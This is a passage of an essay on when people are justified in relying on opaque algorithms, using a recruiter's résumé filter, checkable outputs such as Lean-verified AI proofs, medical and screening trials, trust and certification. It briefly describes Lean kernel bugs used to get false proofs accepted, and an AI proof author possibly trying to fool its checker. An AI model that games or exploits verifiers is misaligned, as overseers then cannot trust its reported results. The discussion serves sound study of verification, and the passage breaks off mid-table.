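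Hallie can notice that a bus is upside down without knowing an image program's internals, but she also needs to know that the testers used only upright buses, which a vendor could tell her. It's harder when two inputs look alike to her but the algorithm treats them very differently. For instance, small changes to a picture of a yellow bus can make a program label it an ostrich.

Buijsman suggests that a mathematical measure of distance could identify similar inputs. One such measure takes the difference between two inputs on each feature, divides it by how much that feature typically varies, and adds up the results. For loan applicants, a gap of £5,000 in income might count for as much as a gap of five years in age. But the lending program may ignore age and reject everyone below a certain income. Two applicants just either side of that cutoff would be close together by the measure but could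 get different decisions. Choosing the right measure requires knowing which features the algorithm responds to, which outsiders often don't know.

Buijsman could answer that he is describing what makes a belief justified, not how anyone finds out that it is. That is a fair answer for an externalist, but it doesn't help Hallie decide what to do about the nurse. She can still gather some evidence from outside the filter by asking the vendor what kinds of résumé it used in its tests. She could also change details of the nurse's résumé that ought not to matter, such as the order of the sections, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, she has a good reason to ignore the verdict. If it doesn't, she has learned less, because she has tried only the changes she thought of, and the filter may be consistently wrong about former nurses.

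A better safeguard against gradual change is to keep grading a random sample of recent cases, since the grader doesn't have to guess which differences matter. This takes time and requires someone who knows the right answers, but intuition seems to be a poor substitute. Buijsman cites research on a model that predicts house prices, in which people who did not know how such models work relied on it more for unfamiliar types of house, where it was less accurate.

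### Answers that anyone can check

Similarity matters much less if someone can check the answer itself. In 2001 Goldman asked how a novice can tell which experts to believe, and gave the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is, without knowing any astronomy. Goldman argued that if an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they never learn what it is. The inference is strongest when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when a doctor picks from tens of thousands of medicines the one that works.

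Goldman used the eclipse to show how a novice can establish an expert's record. Observing it also shows whether that one prediction was right, whatever the astronomer's record, but anyone who wanted to know in 2000 would have had to wait 130 years.

People can check some outputs as soon as they get them. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but a person who is given 89 and 97 can check them in a minute by multiplying, whether they came from a mathematician or an opaque algorithm.

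A puzzle in cryptography ended this way in October 2026. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages. Each curve depended on a "seed", a string of 20 bytes. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Some people suspected the agency of searching for a seed that would produce a secretly weak curve. The most popular story was that an employee had made the seeds from a joke about getting a raise. Anthropic's model Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on the clock.

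*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how the cryptographer who had offered a prize for the answer confirmed it by writing his own version of the procedure. The procedure starts the generator with the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to a particular moment, takes the output 20 bytes at a time, and discards strings that don't give a valid curve. When that moment is set to a time in the early hours of 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string is the seed of the curve P-256.

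The procedure produces ten of the published seeds, which could hardly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 8,000 strings for each second would cover about 5 × 10¹¹ of the roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible strings. A programmer can confirm the match without any opinion about how Claude works or how often it is right.

The procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones. The check alone also doesn't show that nobody rigged the curves. That takes a further argument: even if the agency had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options, far fewer than the roughly 2⁷⁰ needed for a method of planting a weakness that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described.

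### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs are meant to let readers check a result for themselves, but a long proof can be too difficult for even an expert to check. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean. Roughly, the conjecture is that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

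The proof was about as opaque as the model that wrote it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that apparently no human had yet understood it, and that the same was true of almost all the other proofs in the release. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, could not read the paper without an AI's help and called its central construction "alien craziness". But the Lean version had already settled whether the conjecture was true, so a person who only wanted to know that did not have to wait for her to understand the proof.

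Some of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came without a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). These withdrawals don't show that the model's error rate was 3 in 722, mainly because hardly anyone had read the other manuscripts. The three failures were also not independent, since the error was in one manuscript and the other two depended on it.

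Some claims are hard to check line by line but easy to test by asking questions, a method computer scientists call an interactive proof. In a standard illustration, a friend tells a colour-blind woman that one of her two balls is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers would make her almost certain that the colours differ.

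A machine-learning model can play the friend's role. Its developers train it to give an answer and then respond to questions about it from a short, fixed program called the verifier. If they design the questions well, a wrong answer will almost always fail, whatever the model's internals and however unusual the input. After a distribution shift, the model may fail the verifier's questions even when its answer is right, which leaves the user without an answer she can rely on, but the shift won't make the verifier accept wrong answers. The developers need an exact definition of a right answer to design such questions.

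### What a checked proof leaves to trust

Anyone who relies on a checked proof also relies on the checker, and checkers have bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a flaw that could let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any theorem. Notes from Lean (2026) six days later describe a second flaw, which worked even against the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

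On 25 July Ramana Kumar had already posted a false result that depended on this second bug, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The developers say they fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report, according to a statement skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September the security company Trail of Bits described a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It advised readers to list the axioms that a Lean proof depends on, because in this case the list included one that requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

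These bugs are most worrying when the author of a proof, human or machine, is trying to get a false proof past the checker. One precaution is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", although the Lean project warns that a proof could exploit different bugs in both checkers. Trust in a checker therefore rests partly on its track record, but the same record can support trust in thousands of proofs. A mathematician who gets a proof from an unfamiliar model can rely on a kernel that other people have been attacking and repairing for years.

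The checker also cannot confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of an earlier set of AI proofs that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. A statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic can therefore mean something slightly different. Still, reading one statement carefully is usually much less work than reading the proof.

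If the statement is right, the theorem is true, but the written proof that accompanies it may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean can succeed by proving the theorem another way. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written one. They also prove that no general procedure can guarantee faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is harder than problems that computers provably cannot solve. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a student who wants to learn from the written proof, or a mathematician who wants to reuse one of its steps, has to check the written proof separately.

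### Decisions that fit neither route

A record of test results justifies confidence in an output when people have run enough independent tests on similar cases, know the right answers to them, and know how common each answer is in the cases they now face. Daily rain forecasts come close to meeting these conditions, since everyone finds out the next day whether it rained, and forecasters can collect thousands of comparable days. To check an output directly, people need an exact standard for a right answer, a way to apply it that takes less work than finding the answer themselves, and good reason to trust whatever does the checking. For example, someone given 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633 can multiply them on a calculator they already trust, which is easier than finding the factors.

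Test results and direct checks both work poorly in hiring. Hallie's record would not show how the applicants she rejected would have performed. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down, and courts with defendants they keep in jail. Hallie can check parts of an output directly, for example by ringing a university to confirm a degree. But she can't confirm in this way that 15 people are the strongest of 250, and employers disagree about what "strongest" means. There is also no agreed way to check whether a filter favours what its user values.

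She can learn more by combining the two approaches, for example by reading 20 of the 235 rejected résumés, picked at random. If she finds several strong applicants, she knows the filter is missing people and can go back to the pile. If she finds none, then by the same arithmetic as before, adjusted for the small pile, she can be 95% confident that the pile contains no more than about 31 strong applicants, which is still twice the number of people on the shortlist.

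## What the effects of using an algorithm add

Hallie can learn something about her filter by reading a sample of rejected résumés, but she can't learn whether she hires better people with it than without it. That also depends on what she does with the shortlist. An accurate algorithm can leave people no better off if they misread its outputs, ignore them or give it incomplete information, and a test of the algorithm alone won't detect any of these problems.

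### Good answers that did not help

A British trial found a large gap between the medical knowledge in language models and what users got from them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults to imagine having medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

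When the researchers gave the full scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

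In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in about 65% to 75% of its conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not good at telling which. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

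Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

The trial used imaginary illnesses and models from 2024, so it cannot show how a frightened patient would do with a current model. Tests without users can also make a model look worse than it is. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticise a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The testers made it answer A, B, C or D and did not let it ask questions, which is not how patients use it.

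### What a randomised trial can settle

Researchers can measure the effects of using an algorithm by comparing people who use it with similar people who don't. In a randomised trial, chance decides who is in which group. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in age, health and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the use of the algorithm must be the cause. This reasoning doesn't require knowing how the algorithm works, and the result includes the effects of any mistakes people make with it.

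The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening in this way. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

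The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next round of screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93, or 12% fewer with AI. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The trial did show that AI was unlikely to be much worse, because the whole interval falls below the limit of 20% more interval cancers that the researchers had set.

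The clearer benefits were a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading and a rise in the share of cancers that screening caught, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, so that share rose mostly because screening found more cancers rather than because it missed fewer. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, and two years of follow-up cannot show how many.

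Establishing these results did not require explaining the program's scores. However, the results apply to the program, the radiologists and the rules for who reads what, all used together. MASAI did not test what would happen if a hospital used the same program to replace both radiologists.

### Drugs and algorithms

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue that doctors can rely on opaque algorithms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer,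 but in a trial, people who took it developed lung cancer more often. London concludes that when people know little about the causes at work, careful testing matters more than explanation.

The comparison with aspirin supports the idea that people can know what an algorithm does for its users without understanding how it works. It is less helpful about how long that knowledge lasts. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as it did in an old trial, and human bodies change slowly, but companies had released newer models before Bean and colleagues published their results. The researchers say it is unclear whether better models would improve users' results or only widen the gap.

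An effect measured with one model may also be much smaller with another. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets a language model look up medical sources before it answers. On the same 2,207 dermatology questions, the tool raised Gemma 3's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 0.3.

Drugs and algorithms differ in degree. Bacteria evolve, so an antibiotic can stop working even though the pill hasn't changed. A hospital can refuse updates and keep the version that the trial tested, but its patients and scanners may still change, and the old version may become much worse than the alternatives. London partly addresses this by asking hospitals to use an algorithm only for tasks on which it has been tested, and to keep auditing it as conditions change. But if a vendor updates a model every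 few months, a four-year trial like MASAI will usually end up testing a version that nobody uses any more.

### Following advice in the right cases

Many people in Bean's trial received good advice and didn't use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice from an AI and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. Avoiding both is hard because it requires telling correct advice from incorrect, and people who could always do that would seldom need advice.

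Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary), but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better.

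| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling a program, and they would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

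Most of these experiments predate modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI, and found a similar pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measure this shortfall, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The method may also exaggerate the shortfall slightly, since whichever side scored higher may have been partly lucky. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, as they did to some extent in MASAI, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the reason.

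Some results are more encouraging. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't just have been copying its answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that people and AI reliably do well together when they judge separately and a statistical method combines their judgements. This suggests that the difficulty is often in how people use the AI's advice.

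Chanda and colleagues tested their tool on 46 doctors, who answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing the tool's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from answering a second time, since the study had no control group that did so without the tool. Doctors switched to the right answer in 64.3% of the cases where only the tool was right, and kept the right answer in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right at first. Based on the underlying counts, the tool alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by copying it.

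The doctors were much readier to follow the tool when they thought one of its sources supported its answer. This made them more than twice as likely to accept correct advice that contradicted them (76.9% against 34%). But when the advice was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer only 8 times out of 23 if a source seemed to support the advice, compared with 23 times out of 25 if none did. Their willingness to switch was understandable, because in disagreements where one side was right and a source seemed to support the tool, the tool was right 121 times out of 144, and the doctors had no easy way to spot the exceptions.

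In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who worked with a severely biased model made choices only slightly less biased than its recommendations, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Yet employers often treat human review as a safeguard. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

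Designers can help people make better decisions by planning for how they will respond to an algorithm's recommendations. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), participants made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone would let a careful decision-maker be right 76% of the time. Participants knew that every engineer was good but were unsure about applicants for sales and communications. Recommendations that focused on these uncertain cases led to better decisions than the recommendations that were most accurate on their own.

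Using an algorithm can also change how fair decisions are. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to estimate how men and women had done on a maths test, with the average score of similar test-takers as a guide. When the average was not split by gender, participants gave women lower estimates on average, although the women had done better. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the gap disappeared. The results were preliminary, but a plausible explanation is that an algorithm that leaves out gender cannot correct its user's false beliefs about gender.

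### Errors that outcomes hide

Because Hallie's company never sees how rejected applicants would have done, its records would look the same whether the filter had turned away ten strong people or a thousand. If the company uses those records to improve it, the filter's mistakes can persist. For example, if the filter rejects every career changer, the company's records will never show that career changers do well. Breast screening is easier to study because many missed cancers cause symptoms that lead patients to see a doctor, whereas the company doesn't see how rejected applicants do in other jobs.

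A randomised trial can partly solve the problem. The company could split its applicants at random into two equal pools and hire 50 people from each, using the filter for only one. Both pools should contain about the same number of strong applicants, so if the filter picks more of them, it also misses fewer. To learn which kinds of strong applicants the filter misses, the company would have to hire some of the people the filter rejected, which could be expensive if the filter was right about them.

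A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. For example, a company might use a program to score new employees on how likely they are to stay, and give mentors only to those with high scores. If 30 of the 100 high scorers and 60 of the 100 low scorers leave within a year, the program will look accurate. But the company would see the same figures if the scores were random and having a mentor halved a person's chance of leaving. It could test the scores by giving mentors to a random half of each group. If the scores are worthless, about 30% of the people with mentors will leave and about 60% of those without, whatever their scores.

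If doctors stop treating patients who a program predicts will die, those patients will probably die, and each death will count as a correct prediction. A trial that compared death rates with and without the program could reveal the harm, but if a trial only measured how often the predictions came true, the program would appear successful. A useful warning, on the other hand, may be recorded as a false alarm if nurses act on it and the patient stays well.

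### Choosing what to measure

Even a perfect trial shows an algorithm's effects only on the outcomes its designers chose to measure. MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers. A woman deciding whether to have AI-supported screening may care more about her chance of dying from breast cancer, or about avoiding surgery for a tumour that would never have harmed her.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, raises a related objection to the comparison with drugs. In Holm's example, an opaque program recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the program is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it recommends this treatment over the others. Holm accepts that testing may be enough to justify some uses of AI in medicine, but thinks that doctors and patients who decide together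 also need an explanation.

This woman may need to know how patients fare after each treatment more than she needs an explanation of the program. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't fully explain how it works, but can tell the patient how people do on lithium and on the alternatives. The woman could decide in the same way if she had figures on survival, recovery and life afterwards for each treatment. A bare recommendation doesn't give her those figures or show how the program weighed them. As Holm points out, a patient may reject a treatment because it would end an activity that matters greatly to her, and evidence about the treatment's success rate can't determine how much that activity should count.

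Hallie's company might run a large trial and find that people hired with the filter stay longer. If she mainly wants to treat applicants fairly, she will first have to decide what she counts as fair, then find out whether the filter makes her hiring more or less fair.

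## Trust in an algorithm and in those who vouch for it

Hallie is unlikely to run a trial of her filter herself, so she has to take other people's word for most of what she believes about it. In everyday speech, we would say she trusts the filter, the vendor and whoever tested it. Many philosophers would say she can trust the people but only rely on the filter. To rely on an output is to act on the assumption that it is right. Trust is reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

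### What trust adds to reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier argued that someone who trusts risks betrayal, whereas someone who merely relies risks only disappointment. If a shelf collapses under Hallie's books, it hasn't betrayed her. People can rely on other people in the same way, as in Baier's example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed their trust, because they were not depending on his goodwill.

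Baier thought that trust adds dependence on goodwill to mere reliance. As Koskinen (2023) explains in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her to do. Katherine Hawley held that trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to keep it. On Hawley's account, Hallie could trust a vendor that cares only about money, provided it promised her an accurate filter. On all three accounts, she cannot trust the filter itself, because it has no goodwill, does not know that she is counting on it and has promised nothing. If the filter misses strong applicants, it has failed like the shelf, but the vendor has betrayed her if it knew about the problem and hid it.

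C. Thi Nguyen thinks people can also trust objects. On his account, to trust something is to take an unquestioning attitude towards it. A climber who trusts her rope does not keep asking whether it will hold, so she can think about the rock. Hallie trusts her filter in this sense if she opens each shortlist and starts phoning people without wondering about everyone it left out.

Trust, on Nguyen's account, is an attitude that a person can have without good reason. Suppose Hallie has excellent evidence that her filter works but still reads 20 rejected résumés every month. Her reliance is justified, but she does not trust the filter in Nguyen's sense. A colleague who has never seen any evidence and never wonders whether the filter works does trust it, but without justification. So justified reliance is not enough for trust on Nguyen's account or on Baier's. It comes closest to trust on a less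 demanding account by Philip Nickel, who says that people trust a thing when they believe it is worth relying on and that they are entitled to rely on it.

An unquestioning attitude is also riskier towards an algorithm than towards a rope, because applicants and software versions change. But just as a climber can inspect her rope before she sets off and then stop thinking about it, Hallie could check her filter at fixed times.

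### Testimony or an instrument reading

Someone can learn the temperature by reading a thermometer or by asking a neighbour. Philosophers call the neighbour's answer testimony, and many think people may believe testimony unless they have reason to doubt it. Few would say the same about an unfamiliar, untested gauge. It therefore matters whether an algorithm's output is more like the neighbour's answer or the thermometer's reading.

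Language models' answers are easily compared to testimony because they come in sentences and users can ask the models what they meant. The comparison partly fits even Hallie's filter. Torsten Wilholt has pointed out that scientists who work together must trust one another to make acceptable value judgements, for example about which errors are worth risking. A shortlist also reflects value judgements, such as how much a career break should count against someone. In this respect it is more like a colleague's recommendation than a temperature reading.

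The main argument against the comparison is that speakers take responsibility for what they say. A neighbour who lies or is careless can expect blame, which gives her a reason to be accurate and her listeners a reason to believe her. A filter is not answerable to anyone, and Sanford Goldberg argues that this is why depending on an instrument differs from depending on a person. But instruments are designed by people who do have responsibilities, and someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers and builders. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take a middle position. They argue that users can have "quasi-trust" in an instrument because they expect it to work as it should, but they agree that this is not moral trust.

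The argument from responsibility seems stronger. A model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so nobody is entitled to believe it by default just because it writes in sentences. Hallie should ask who tested it and on what, as she would about any instrument. A shortlist also reflects value judgements, which give her more to ask about but no reason to believe the shortlist more readily.

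### Certificates

The answers to those questions will be testimony, even if the shortlist is not. Hallie has seen the 15 names herself, but the vendor told her how the filter did on 300 graded résumés, and journalists told her that such filters tend to repeat past bias. Scientists are often in the same position. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that in large collaborations no member can vouch for the whole result, so each has to trust the others. Peer review reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it, because people then have to trust the reviewers.

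Schmidt and Blatt conclude that certification is the most important resource for most users and for people affected by an algorithm. These people lack the technical background to assess reliability, and they would struggle to pick a good expert because individual experts vary widely. An institution that applies recognised standards, under constant scrutiny from other experts, is easier to identify. Schmidt and Blatt think trust in such institutions is usually reasonable in liberal democracies, where free speech lets critics expose misconduct, but unlikely to be reasonable without that scrutiny. They also want certificates to cover user training, since reliability depends partly on who reads the output. A certificate for Hallie's filter alone would not show that managers read its shortlists correctly.

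A certificate is stronger evidence of quality when bad products rarely get one. Suppose a certifier passes 90% of good filters and 10% of bad ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a filter is good by nine. Now suppose the vendor can hire five such certifiers, whose mistakes are independent, and show customers only the passes. A bad filter has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, and a good filter is almost certain to get one, so a certificate multiplies the odds by only about 2.4. A customer who sees one certificate can't tell how many certifiers the vendor tried unless the certifiers also publish the failing results.

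### When nobody can answer for a step

Koskinen argues that with some algorithms there is nobody suitable to trust. She starts from the widely held view that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their work. Instruments fit this view as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who built it to have followed accepted procedures and made acceptable choices. But even the developers of a neural network cannot fully understand how it reaches its results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the choices built into it.

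One of her examples is a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. The patch works from different angles and in different light, though it is not entirely clear why. Biased data did not cause the weakness, so a scientist whose classifier made this mistake could not trace it to a colleague's careless data collection.

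Computational reliabilism does not solve Koskinen's problem, because tests give scientists a reason to rely on a program but no one to trust. Koskinen also considers treating a scientist and her program as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the human can monitor how the instrument works, which opacity prevents. Andy Clark does not require continual monitoring, but on his version the scientist would answer for something she cannot oversee.

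This argument is more convincing about responsibility than about reliance. The makers of lithium tablets could not explain how lithium steadies mood, but they could answer for the purity of the tablets and the warnings on the packet. Hallie's vendor can likewise answer for its training data, its tests and its decision to sell the filter. It cannot answer in the same way for a preference that nobody chose or looked for. The filter might have learned, for example, to mark down people who took time off to care for a parent, and a certifier who never tested for this can't rule it out.

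### Whose interests the algorithm serves

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, Dowding and Taylor (2024) ask whether an algorithm serves the person it acts for. They use principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study delegation. For example, a car owner (the principal) hands a repair to a mechanic (the agent), who knows more about cars and may do unnecessary work to earn more. The owner could watch every step, but that could take as much effort as doing the repair himself.

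An algorithm can select for something other than what its user wants, even though it doesn't have interests as a mechanic does. Dowding and Taylor imagine a film recommender that learns to predict a person's choices from pictures of flames, smoke and damaged buildings, when he wants action and adventure. Its suggestions may be good until it is applied to a new range of films in which flames and action no longer go together.

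The company that supplies an algorithm does have interests, and Dowding and Taylor call many algorithms "double agents" because they serve the company as well as the user. An online shop can steer customers towards products with higher markups. A customer who gets a poor recommendation may not know whether the shop exploited her or the algorithm made a mistake. She can judge whether she is better off than before she used the algorithm, but not whether she could be better off still. If Hallie's vendor quietly ranked applicants higher when they paid for a premium account, her hires might still be better than the ones she used to make.

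Dowding and Taylor deliberately set aside harm to people who have no say in whether anyone uses the algorithm. A filter could therefore serve Hallie's company well and treat applicants badly. Hallie wants to be fair to applicants, so such a filter would not fully serve her either.

The proposed solution relies on institutions. People buy coffee from strangers without inspecting the kitchen because food-safety rules and competition protect them. Users of algorithms likewise need several products to choose from and third parties to evaluate them. Users learn little about how a product works from a third party's pass or fail rating, but the rating conveys an expert's judgement efficiently if the third party is sufficiently informed, competent and impartial.

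### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring decision unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool and must have no financial interest in the company that uses or sells it.

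For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of that group selected by the highest share selected from any group. Suppose 100 of Hallie's 250 applicants are men and 150 are women, and the filter picks eight men and seven women. It selects 8% of the men and 4.7% of the women, so the ratio for women is 0.58. If two of the men's places had gone to women, the ratio would have been 1, so with a shortlist this small, two places can change a worrying result to a perfect one.

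Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but the law does not require them for age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a low ratio can still comply. The calculation also ignores whether the people selected are any good, so a lottery would score close to 1 over a large number of applicants. The figures may also come partly from other employers, since the city's rules allow an audit to pool their data in some circumstances.

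If the vendor shows Hallie a recent audit with ratios close to 1, she can infer that the tool selected applicants in the audit data at similar rates across groups. She can't tell from the audit whether the tool found the strongest people in each group, or whether it will treat her own applicants the same way.

An applicant may not find an audit to read. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law largely by responding to complaints. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a report by the New York State Comptroller's office, says that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about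 hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right place. If a company has published no audit, an applicant can't tell whether it uses no such tool, believes the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

A New York auditor can do the required calculation from a table of counts, but in late 2026 two AI companies gave outside evaluators far more information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators would see it and publish their conclusions. The six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's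 risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. At least two of them have narrower and shorter access than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't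 be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought the pilot fell short of the promise.

The evaluators write their own reports, but the companies can limit what they publish.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out | What the evaluators can say about it |
|---|---|---|
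| METR's access at Anthropic, as announced in October | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Whether they think a redaction is justified, without revealing the content |
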